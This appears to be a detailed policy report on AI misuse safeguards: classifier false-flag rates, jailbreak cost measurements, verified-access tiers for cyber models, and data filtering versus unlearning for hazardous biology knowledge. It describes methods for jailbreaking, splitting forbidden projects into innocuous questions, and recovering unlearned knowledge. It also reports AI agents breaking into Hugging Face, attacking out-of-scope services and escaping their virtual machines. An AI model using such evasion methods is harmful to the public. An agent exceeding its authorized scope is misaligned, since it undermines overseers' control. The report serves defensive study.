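Whether this is acceptable depends on what the provider does with flagged requests. Refusing them automatically may be fine, since only one harmless request in 200 goes unanswered and most users can rephrase it or look elsewhere. But some users will be refused more often than others. The security firm may get refusals every day, even if someone who asks for recipes never does.

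Human review of every flag is much harder to justify. At five minutes each, 50,095 flags would take about 4,200 hours, and a reviewer would read more than 500 harmless requests for each harmful one. Running a second automatic check first would make sense. If that check cleared 99% of the false flags and kept 90% of the true ones, reviewers would get about 500 harmless requests and 86 harmful ones, or one harmful request in every seven. Reading them all would take about 50 hours.

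Banning an account after a single flag would be a bad policy because nearly everyone banned would be innocent. Repeated flags are better evidence, but simply counting them punishes heavy users. A customer who sends 100 harmless requests has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. If the security firm sends 10,000 files in a night, it can expect about 50 false flags, and probably more, because its work resembles what the filter is designed to detect. A provider should therefore compare the number of flags with how much the customer uses the model, and have someone read the requests before closing the account.

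Repeated flags are still useful against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through, he has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, but he will also have set off about 13 flags. The provider has a chance to stop him if it reviews flagged accounts instead of only refusing requests.

Reducing false flags helps, but most flags could still be wrong. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless requests, it would produce about 5,000 false flags and still 95 true ones, so about 2% of flags would be right.

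### What the text of a request cannot show

Even a filter that interpreted every request correctly would make some mistakes, because people with different aims can send the same request. Wybitul's example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. The novice and the security firm can likewise send the same request for an exploit. A filter that has only the text must either allow both requests, which helps the novice, or block both, which is an over-refusal for the firm.

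A better classifier doesn't solve this, because the text doesn't contain the missing information. The provider needs information about the user that the user can't easily make up, which identity checks and other verification are meant to supply.

It is also hard to recognize a project spread over many requests from the text of just one. Wybitul describes how a task that a model would refuse as a whole can be split into ordinary questions that it answers. A filter that scores requests one at a time gives each question a low score and doesn't combine the scores. An exchange classifier does somewhat better because it reads the earlier conversation, but a project can span several conversations and several weeks.

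Only a review of the account's history might reveal such a project, and it has the same dual-use problem. A graduate student in virology also asks hundreds of related questions, and the history alone may not show which user is dangerous. The review also requires the provider to keep and examine many harmless conversations. OpenAI's experiment with sending itself only a narrow warning signal is an attempt to detect such projects with less intrusion.

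### How much effort the safeguards withstand

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that the institute found one in every system it had tested. It also reports that the expert effort needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

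The increase is large, but it doesn't apply to all models or subjects. AISI found that protection varied hugely with the provider, the type of request and whether the weights were open. Xander Davies leads AISI's red team, which attacks models to test them. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, he attributed the improvement to companies' investment in defences such as separate classifiers, not to the models becoming more capable. A company can't assume that its next model will be harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable.

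AISI's results from 2026 are less encouraging. In February, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When it tested GPT-5.5 that spring, it found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks where the model acts over many steps. The jailbreak took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The figures for biology and cyber come from different models and requests, so they don't show whether safeguards in general are getting stronger or weaker.

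Protection against cheaper attacks varies widely between models. The nonprofit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those two above $14,200. FAR.AI calls its test a floor because it used basic attacks, so a model that passes can still be jailbroken by AISI's specialists.

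Several hours of expert work is a real obstacle for a novice but a small expense for a well-funded group. A novice may not have to do the work, though, since he can copy a published jailbreak or use a model with weaker safeguards. AISI also cautions that its measure records only whether a model complies, not whether the answer is accurate or a novice could use it.

### Repair after release

A jailbreak is worth more to an attacker the longer it keeps working. A provider that runs its own filters can change them for every user at once, including users who already know the jailbreak. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* says that AISI's team normally reports what it finds to the companies, which then try to fix it. With Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic can add a new attack to the training data and retrain a small classifier without changing the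 main model.

A provider can repair a filter this way only if it runs the filter itself, because anyone who has the model's weights can run the model without the filter or ignore the repaired version.

Repairing a safeguard depends on someone noticing the flaw and on the fix working. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Reward programs for outsiders who report flaws may help developers find them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre support such programs to help keep safeguards working after release.

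Providers also have to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a common scale for this. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the scale gives each jailbreak zero to three points for how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Capability matters most, because a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools is not urgent. The Forum is still collecting comments on the draft and advises against relying on it yet.

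The same control lets a provider correct a filter that is too strict, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards.

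## Opening restricted capabilities to verified users

If Finder's provider has checked who its users are, it can answer the security firm's request for an exploit and refuse the same request from the novice. Wybitul describes how such a system could work, and OpenAI has run one for cybersecurity since February 2026.

### Wybitul's framework

The proposal concerns grey-zone requests, which may be harmless or harmful depending on who sends them and why. The system refuses these by default but answers users who hold the right credential. The provider works with experts to sort sensitive subjects into categories, and decides what a user must prove to access each one. While the model produces an answer, a classifier checks whether it belongs to a restricted category. If it does, the system checks the user's credentials before releasing it.

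Wybitul's example for pathogen biology has three levels of risk:

| Risk | Example | What the user must show |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | Nothing |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique | Proof of identity |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certification |

A vaccine researcher who asks about viral surface proteins would get an answer if she had already shown a biosafety certificate. Otherwise, the system would show her a message naming the certificate she needs, which is more useful than an ordinary refusal. When the classifier is unsure, the system could let the model answer but keep more detailed records and run another safety check before she sees the result. It could also tighten an account's limits after repeated violations.

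The categories are difficult to draw up because biosafety levels and similar official lists mostly classify whole organisms or compounds, and many questions about a dangerous virus are harmless. Wybitul therefore wants experts to divide work on a pathogen into parts, such as obtaining, growing and purifying it, and to rate each part by how often it serves harmful and harmless ends. He takes some encouragement from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose schedules list the precursors of controlled compounds as well as the compounds themselves.

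But he concedes that some harmful projects may consist entirely of parts that legitimate work also needs. Exploit development is probably an example, since a security firm goes through much the same steps as a criminal group. The provider can't tell the two apart by using finer categories, so it has to rely on the credential.

### What verification costs

Wybitul puts the one-time cost of checking a user's identity through an existing service at less than $2. The check confirms only the user's name, so a criminal with a valid passport could pass it. Wybitul expects identity checks mainly to help investigators trace users after an incident and to deter people who don't want to be traced. For high-risk categories, he would rely on certificates that governments already issue, such as those for handling dangerous pathogens. These provide more information about the holder, but someone trained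 to handle a virus safely could still have bad intentions.

He also estimates that a classifier so crude that it required verification for every question about pathogens would affect about 0.85% of queries, based on Anthropic's usage data. This is an upper bound for the subject, but it averages over all users, including people who write marketing copy and would never face the check. A microbiologist would face it on her first day. A provider would learn more by tracking how many people need to verify themselves, how long approval takes and how many honest applicants fail.

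A provider can use verification to give approved users capabilities it now refuses to everyone. Wybitul argues that legitimate users can only gain from this, because anyone who dislikes the check can skip it and be refused as before. The effect on safety is less certain. Some people would get answers that nobody could get before, so the checks have to stop nearly all adversaries, and approved users have to keep control of their accounts.

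Providers can also put questions that models now answer for anyone behind verification, to stop attackers from splitting a forbidden project into innocent-looking questions. Every unverified user then loses access to those answers. Wybitul thinks this tradeoff is already worthwhile in pathogen biology, but expects providers in many other fields to prefer keeping current access.

### Separate models or a check at the moment of use

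Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that a provider can restrict a dangerous capability either by serving a model without it or by checking for permission only when somebody uses it.

If the general model lacks the ability to write exploits, a novice who gets past every filter still can't get one from it. But the provider then needs another model for users who are allowed that ability. Wybitul considers separate models very robust but impractical, because a provider that needs a separate model for each category of capability might have to maintain dozens.

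Checking identity at the moment of use lets one model serve everyone, and users don't have to apply for access until they need it. But the system must first detect that someone is using a restricted capability, so an attacker who hides this from the classifier avoids the identity check. Wybitul also suggested putting each kind of restricted knowledge in a removable module of the model, but nobody had tested his version.

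OpenAI has mixed the two approaches. It offers its specialized cyber models only to approved customers. But its general models, which are available to everybody, still have much of the same ability, though it is hidden. OpenAI therefore doesn't get the full protection of Shah and colleagues' first option.

### From a pilot to four levels of access

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber program on February 5, 2026, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that restrictions meant to prevent harm had hindered good-faith work. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated process, and a few organizations could request more permissive models by invitation.

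In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion of the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the general model fine-tuned to refuse less. Customers in the highest tiers could use it to examine compiled programs, a task that Anthropic's Opus 5 blocks for ordinary users. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of the next version. In June, OpenAI initially gave GPT-5.6 Sol to only 20 government-approved partners, The Next Web reported.

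In August, OpenAI divided the program, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers named Blue and Red. In November it added a further approval within Red for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. OpenAI's help page for the program, as it stood in late November, gives these levels:

| Level | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | General models, including Astra, with standard safeguards |
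| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work such as code review, malware analysis and testing repairs |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on general models including Astra, for writing exploits and authorized attacks |
| GPT-6 Cyber approval | Selected Red customers | GPT-6 Cyber |

A company that wants to check its own code would apply for Blue. The security firm, which has to prove flaws by exploiting them, would need Red. It could use Red on a client's systems if the client had explicitly authorized the test, but it couldn't share its access with the client or build it into a product.

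Approval isn't automatic, and customers can't buy it. OpenAI asks organizations about their security work and how they intend to use the models. It also considers an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is much harder to verify than an identity or a job.

### What each tier unlocks

Blue and Red differ more than their names suggest. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI measured how often its models respond to advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack, getting around a login, or gaining more rights on a computer than an account should have.

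| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

At the time of this test, Blue removed the cyber filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model answered only about five more requests out of 1,000 advanced ones. Most of the refusals came from the model's own training, so OpenAI had to train another model to remove them. A provider that plans to open a capability to approved users by switching off a filter should first check how much the model refuses without the filter.

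Blue may still be useful despite this result, because the test contains the kind of work that OpenAI reserves for Red, and many defenders mainly need help with code review or malware. The test also measures whether a model responds, not whether the response works.

In August, Red tier customers seem to have gained more from fewer refusals than from extra skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol, the general model, on ExploitGym, which tests turning known flaws into working exploits. But Sol did better on an open-ended test of finding and reporting flaws, partly because the specialized model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did best on a harder exploit test under the standard limit of 300 steps, although the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. If Sol is about as skilled as the restricted model, a jailbreak that removes Sol's refusals gives an attacker much of what OpenAI reserves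 for Red customers.

GPT-6 Cyber is a clearer improvement. OpenAI says, in an announcement quoted in CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026), that it outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI rates the new model as Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

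According to Newsbricks' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Cyber for Security Testing*, GPT-6 Cyber completed 96% of requests to build exploits and 97% of requests for authorized attacks. These categories probably differ from those in the August test, so the figures don't show whether GPT-6 Cyber refuses less than its predecessor.

Such a model could help defenders a great deal. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. Mozilla has already fixed many of them. The researchers also tried it on 1,724 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and got working exploits for 948. These results come from the company that made the model, and there is less evidence of what customers achieve through Daybreak. One customer, the security firm SpecterOps, told OpenAI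 that GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work in under a day that earlier models hadn't managed after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose to publish that comment, so it is weak evidence about the typical customer.

### Keeping an approved account in the right hands

Verification establishes who opened an account, but somebody else may be using it a month later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply for Finder's exploit tier, 20 of them criminals, and the check rejects 90% of the criminals and 5% of everyone else. It would approve 2 criminals and 9,481 other people. If three more criminals later took over accounts belonging to those other people, they would outnumber the two who passed the check.

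- Criminals approved: 0.10 × 20 = 2
- Honest applicants rejected: 0.05 × 9,980 = 499
- Honest applicants approved: 9,980 − 499 = 9,481
- Accounts stolen in a year, if thieves take over 0.5% of the honest ones: 0.005 × 9,481 ≈ 47

On these numbers, the provider would gain far more from protecting accounts than from stricter vetting. A check that caught every criminal would keep out two more, and would probably also turn away more honest people. A measure that prevented 90% of account thefts would protect about 43 accounts.

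OpenAI requires individuals who want Blue to be at least 18, have a paid plan and own a physical security key, a small device that proves their identity when they sign in. It also switches off passwords, text message codes and the usual email recovery, since a thief could use any of these to get into the account. But a member who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account for good. Existing individual members had until October 1, 2026 to meet these requirements.

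After an organization is approved, Daybreak stays off until an administrator turns it on for particular employees or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, an approved employee also has to switch it on before making a request. With earlier models, a program that sent API requests without naming a tier could get the highest tier its owner was approved for. From GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, such a program gets standard safeguards. An employee who only wants help with a spreadsheet formula is therefore less likely to be using a model that writes exploits.

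For GPT-6 Cyber, requests through the API must also come from a network address on an approved list. A criminal who stole a firm's API key, the code that identifies its software to OpenAI, would also have to send requests from the firm's network. None of these measures stops an approved employee from misusing the model, so OpenAI still needs to monitor what people do with it.

Some customers want no records kept of their use, which conflicts with monitoring. Daybreak approval doesn't include an exemption from data retention, and OpenAI warned in April that permissive models might come with limits on uses it can't see. It was especially concerned about customers who reach its models through another company's platform, where it may know little about the user or the purpose. By November, a project with a retention exemption could use GPT-6 Cyber if it set up Private Safety Processing, which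 is probably the warning system that OpenAI was testing in August.

### Approved users and unreliable agents

An honest customer can still cause harm if the model attacks the wrong target. Security firms increasingly let a model work as an agent on a network without anyone approving each step. A firm may have permission to test a client's website but not the payment service connected to it. OpenAI had reason to worry about this because its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July.

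CyberScoop reported that part of GPT-6 Cyber's training imitated that incident. OpenAI then tested whether the model would exploit a service it could reach but that was outside its assignment. According to Help Net Security, the model left the service alone in 99.93% of tests without special safety instructions and in 100% of tests with them.

The result is good, but it doesn't show that the instructions helped. A failure rate of 0.07% is one failure in about 1,400 tests. If OpenAI also ran 1,400 tests with the instructions and saw no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2%. A firm that gives agents thousands of tasks may therefore eventually see an agent go out of bounds, although most tasks will be less likely to provoke this mistake than a test designed to do so.

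A firm can reduce the damage by keeping its agents on isolated machines and limiting what they can access. OpenAI recommends both, along with a mode in which a separate check examines risky actions before the agent takes them. In August, OpenAI was encouraging customers to use this mode but didn't require it. For GPT-6 Cyber, it added monitoring for actions that go beyond what the user has authorized. Isolation failed in controlled tests, where agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined several flaws to break out of their virtual machines and run code on the host computers.

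### Anthropic's and Google's versions

Anthropic started with a much smaller group of users, making Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected organizations through Project Glasswing. It later offered Fable and Mythos as one model with different safeguards. Reports in autumn 2026 described a three-tier Anthropic access program. Google also released Gemini 4 Argon in stages, starting with restricted access.

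Using one model for two groups saves the cost of training and testing a second one. This can work only if most of the restrictions are outside the weights, in filters that the provider can change for each customer. In OpenAI's test of Blue, removing the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol left nearly all the refusals in place, because those restrictions were in the weights. Sharing a model also makes the less restricted product no harder to steal than the more restricted one. If Fable and Mythos share the same weights, someone who stole Fable's would also have Mythos.

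A short list of organizations is easier to vet than thousands of individuals, but outsiders may still gain access. Unauthorized people reportedly gained access to Mythos despite its restrictions. Each approved organization has employees, and often contractors, whose accounts can be misused or stolen. A provider therefore has to consider how many people can reach the model, which may be far more than the number of approved customers.

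### Defenders who find their tier too weak

Some security researchers say Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays this complaint from TechCrunch. How justified it is depends on the task. A strong model that occasionally refuses is probably better for reviewing code than a weaker one that never does. But a strong model that completes 2% of requests to write an exploit is close to useless for that task, and an attacker with a weaker model may be better off.

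Blue's reduced refusals also haven't kept up with new models. In late November, they covered GPT-6 Sol and several older models, but the standard safeguards still applied to Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models, so members who wanted fewer refusals had to use an older model. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. Until then, the Blue members who most need Red are probably independent researchers. They can't apply because OpenAI accepts applications for Red only from organizations, although a few individuals have access as exceptions.

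A provider could answer the complaint by making Blue more permissive for everyone in it, but Blue has the lighter vetting. If thousands of individuals could get exploits after showing a passport and buying a security key, a patient criminal could too. It might be better to let individuals qualify for Red with other evidence, such as a record of flaws they have found and reported responsibly. Such a record is hard to fake and software makers could confirm it, but it takes years to build, so this route would still exclude newcomers.

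### Privacy and the use of defenders' data

Identity checks link a user's real name to everything they ask a model. Wybitul warns that this creates risks of surveillance and leaks. The danger is greater for security firms, whose requests may describe flaws that their clients haven't fixed yet. Anyone who stole the provider's logs would learn which companies were vulnerable and how to attack them. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and logging systems that protect individual users, such as Anthropic's Clio, which monitors how people use a model.

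A dispute over Daybreak Blue shows how easily a provider can lose its users' trust on this point. In late October, OpenAI began telling members that it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, including its safeguards against cyber misuse. The notice applied even to people who had opted out of data sharing. Some of them were angry because they feared OpenAI would use their work to train models competing with their businesses.

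Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told CyberScoop that the company had since clarified to customers that they could still opt out of training. He said OpenAI would use the data to prevent abuse and would not train models on defenders' work. His statement answers the main objection, but it also corrects what the company had told its members a week earlier. A provider has good reason to examine the activity of people with extra permissions, but it should tell them before they join which records it will keep and whether it will use those records to train a filter or a general model.

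### People without recognized credentials

Requiring any credential excludes some people who deserve access. Many countries don't issue the certificates Wybitul suggests for biology, and a scientist who studies viruses only on a computer may never have needed one. He proposes that providers work with regional authorities and approve people individually in the meantime. Individual approval would be fairer, but it would cost much more than $2 per person, and reviewers would have to judge unfamiliar documents.

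OpenAI promised in April to avoid arbitrary decisions by using clear, objective criteria, and wrote that it didn't want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But the process it describes in November gives it a good deal of discretion, especially in judging how much an applicant could contribute to security in general. A large firm with famous clients can make that case more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program. OpenAI may need some discretion, because criminals can learn to meet any published checklist. If it published its rejection rate and usual reasons for rejection, and offered an appeal, outsiders could at least see whom the process leaves out.

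Some organizations could benefit from restricted capabilities without having access themselves. OpenAI has a partner program in which trained staff at security companies operate the models and customers receive the results. Partners can also build approved functions into their products, with limits on what the software does and shows. A small hospital with no security staff could learn which of its systems need repair without being able to request an exploit. This lets more organizations benefit without adding many people to the most permissive tier, but the hospital has to pay a partner and trust it with its systems.

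### Why biology needs different checks

Daybreak covers only cybersecurity, and its rules would not carry over easily to biology. In cybersecurity, the provider can ask whether the owner of a system has agreed to a test. A contract can prove the agreement, which covers particular machines. A virus has no owner who can give such consent. The nearest equivalent would be approval of a particular experiment by a laboratory's biosafety committee or a government agency. A provider can learn more about a request from such approval than from a researcher's general qualifications, but the approval comes late, because scientists ask many of their questions while they are still deciding what experiment to propose.

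Requiring qualifications would also have done little to stop the five scientists whose accounts Anthropic banned, since they might well have held the certificates in Wybitul's table. Credentials are better at keeping out novices, who have none. To vet skilled users, the provider would need to know more about the project and the institution behind it, as in the chikungunya case, and to keep checking after approval.

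In its best-documented concession to biologists, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's safeguards by narrowing the filter for every user, without verifying anyone. This is cheaper and fairer than checking credentials, as long as the requests it lets through are safe to answer for anyone. A verified tier could help the virology and toxicology researchers whom this change left out, but a mistaken approval might do far more harm in those fields than in cybersecurity. A provider could reasonably refuse the most dangerous virology requests from everyone, whatever their credentials.

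## Leaving a capability out of a model

A provider that plans to refuse the most dangerous virology questions from everyone can offer a public model that lacks the knowledge to answer them. A jailbreak then can't extract that knowledge, and a thief who takes the weights has to add it back.

The developer can filter the subject out of the training data, or train on everything and rely on unlearning afterwards. Filtering is harder to arrange, because the developer has to decide what to remove before an expensive training run, but its effect seems to last longer.

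### From a subject to a filtered model

The developer starts by choosing a subject and defining it precisely enough for software to recognize it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, chose facts about virology, genetic engineering and bioweapons that are fairly harmless in themselves but close to what an attacker would need. They took their definition from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, and the 24,453 documents that accompany it.

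The developer then has to label the training data, which is far too large for people to read. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the same project, describes searching more than 400 million documents for about 6,000 terms that rarely appear outside the subject. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 90% of the total, stay in the training data. A small language model can read the rest and separate text about the dangerous subject from text that only mentions a pathogen. The whole process added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

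Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of labelling documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a set of written rules was the most accurate, but running it over all the data would have cost too much. The researchers instead chose a much smaller model, fine-tuned in the same way as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Adding Sonnet as a second check backfired, and the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained with no filter at all. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model-written documents used to compare the labelling methods were too unlike real ones. A developer therefore can't judge a filter only by its score on labelled examples.

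After labelling, the developer removes every document above a chosen threshold, adds enough other text to keep the amount of training the same, and trains the model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter skipped the small language model and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, removing 8.42% of the main training set. Finally, the developer compares the result with a model trained on unfiltered data, both on the removed subject and on everything else. Neighbouring subjects need the closest look, because in Anthropic's experiment most of the harm from an overly strict filter was to the model's performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

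### How much the filters removed

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They first had to fix the WMDP-Bio test, because a model could score 46% just by picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but still above chance. They showed no clear loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

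Anthropic's result is much smaller. Its filter cut accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would again score 25%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, because the model lost 2.9 of the 8.7 points it had scored above chance. They found no significant loss in prose, code, science or general knowledge, and the results for mathematics were noisy. But even the unfiltered model scored so little above chance on weapons questions that the experiment couldn't show much.

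Studies suggest that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. At the largest size, removing medical documents left a model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. Removing individual tokens instead reduced that fraction to less than one seven-thousandth. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, saw the same trend in models with up to 5 billion weights. As the models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others.

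None of these models is larger than O'Brien and colleagues', and the trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that filtering misses. Companies may already know more about this than they have published. According to OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), the company filtered out harmful material, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman of EleutherAI complained in the same article that the labs reveal very little about such work. Casper and colleagues write that developers often don't report how much data they removed, which makes comparison difficult.

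A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may still try to answer questions about it. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. A provider would probably prefer the model to refuse, so the researchers trained their models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical tokens learned this well, and refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did. But the model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

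### What unlearning changes

Unlearning starts from a finished model and changes its weights with more training. One common method, gradient difference, makes the model worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject while keeping it good at predicting other text. Training normally lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Gradient difference lowers this quantity instead:

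total loss = −(loss on the unwanted subject) + α × (loss on everything else)

The total falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted subject. The number α sets how strongly the training protects everything else. Another method, RMU, disturbs the model's activations when it processes text about the unwanted subject. A third method trains the model on wrong answers.

All of these can lower a test score without removing the knowledge. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes an experiment to check whether the knowledge is still there. Suppose a model has been trained to unlearn the dates of several hundred historical events. The tester trains it on four-fifths of those dates and then asks for the rest. Learning that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 doesn't help anyone guess the year of an unrelated treaty, so if the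 model now gets the remaining dates right, it must have kept them through the unlearning.

Deeb and Roger trained models on 628 facts and tested them on 157 others. They defined the recovery rate as the unlearned model's accuracy after this training, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. For knowledge from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method they tried. This slightly overstates the recovery, because a model can get some answers right by guessing, but most of the knowledge was still there. For example, if the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one scored 62% after retraining, the recovery rate would be about 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained only 82% of the original's lead over guessing.

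The result was different for invented birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning just before the unlearning. For these, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Researchers who test unlearning on facts they have recently added to a model may therefore overestimate how well it works. A low recovery rate also doesn't prove that the facts are gone, because a method that hid each fact separately could produce one too.

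### Recovering knowledge and teaching it afresh

Further training can raise a model's score by making knowledge still in the weights accessible again, or by teaching the model something it never knew or no longer has. Recovering knowledge the model still has may not require training on any dangerous material. The experiments on filtering and unlearning differ in which of these two effects they measure.

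| Experiment | Later training on | What a higher score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger | Facts unrelated to the ones in the test | The knowledge was still in the weights |
| O'Brien and colleagues, ordinary text | Encyclopedia articles | Mostly the same |
| O'Brien and colleagues, specialist text | Up to 305 million tokens on the removed subject | Recovery or new learning |
| Roland and colleagues | About 0.5 million tokens on the removed subject | Mostly recovery, since so little text can't teach much |
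| Rathi and Radford | Medical papers, until the model matches an unfiltered one | Recovery or new learning |

O'Brien and colleagues' test with ordinary text is the clearest comparison between the two approaches. They trained filtered models and a model treated with circuit breaking on encyclopedia articles. Circuit breaking is a relative of unlearning that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous text. The training quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' dangerous knowledge.

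The filtered models resisted training on specialist text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the models with safeguards added after training. Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for ordinary document filtering. Restoring a model's medical ability took 1.5 times as much text after removing medical documents as after unlearning, and 13 times as much after removing medical tokens. The studies used different subjects and unlearning methods, which may explain some of the disagreement. Medicine is also so broad that a document filter probably leaves much of it in the training data. Filtering lasted longer than unlearning in both studies, but a developer can't count on a tenfold advantage.

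The cost in money is low either way. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with a suitable dataset could undo the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' model for less than $100. The paper's own experiment used models with up to 3 billion weights that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing all viral proteins from the training data made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, but barely changed their predictions for other proteins. In the largest model, nearly all the clearly measurable loss was in one family, the retroviruses. Training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for at most $80 in computing. This was almost entirely new learning, since the models had never seen the sequences.

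The cost rose with the size of the model, so it might become an obstacle for much larger ones. Collecting the data can already cost far more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and that dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute. Most of the relevant protein data, by contrast, is public. A novice may be unable to collect or use either kind of data, but a well-funded group that employs a biologist might manage both.

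### Knowledge that useful work also needs

A filter that removes whole documents also removes their harmless parts. A report on the war in Syria might contain two sentences about a skin disease, and a filter for medicine would have to either keep those sentences or discard the whole report. Rathi and Radford instead label each token. The model still trains on the rest of the document, but it learns nothing from the medical tokens, either because the training ignores its predictions for them or because a blank marker replaces them. For the same loss of medical ability, this reduced the model's ability in biology less than removing documents did. It still caused some loss, because there is no clean boundary between medicine and biology. *DETER* (2026) objects more generally that stricter filtering always removes more wanted ability along with the unwanted. It proposes alternating ordinary training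 with training that suppresses the capability, instead of relying only on data chosen beforehand.

Some users need the knowledge that the filter removes. For closed models, Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered version and trusted users a complete one. A vaccine researcher would then go through the same kind of check as a Daybreak customer.

### Mislabelled data

Even Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, they randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels. A small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, and each further increase had a smaller effect.

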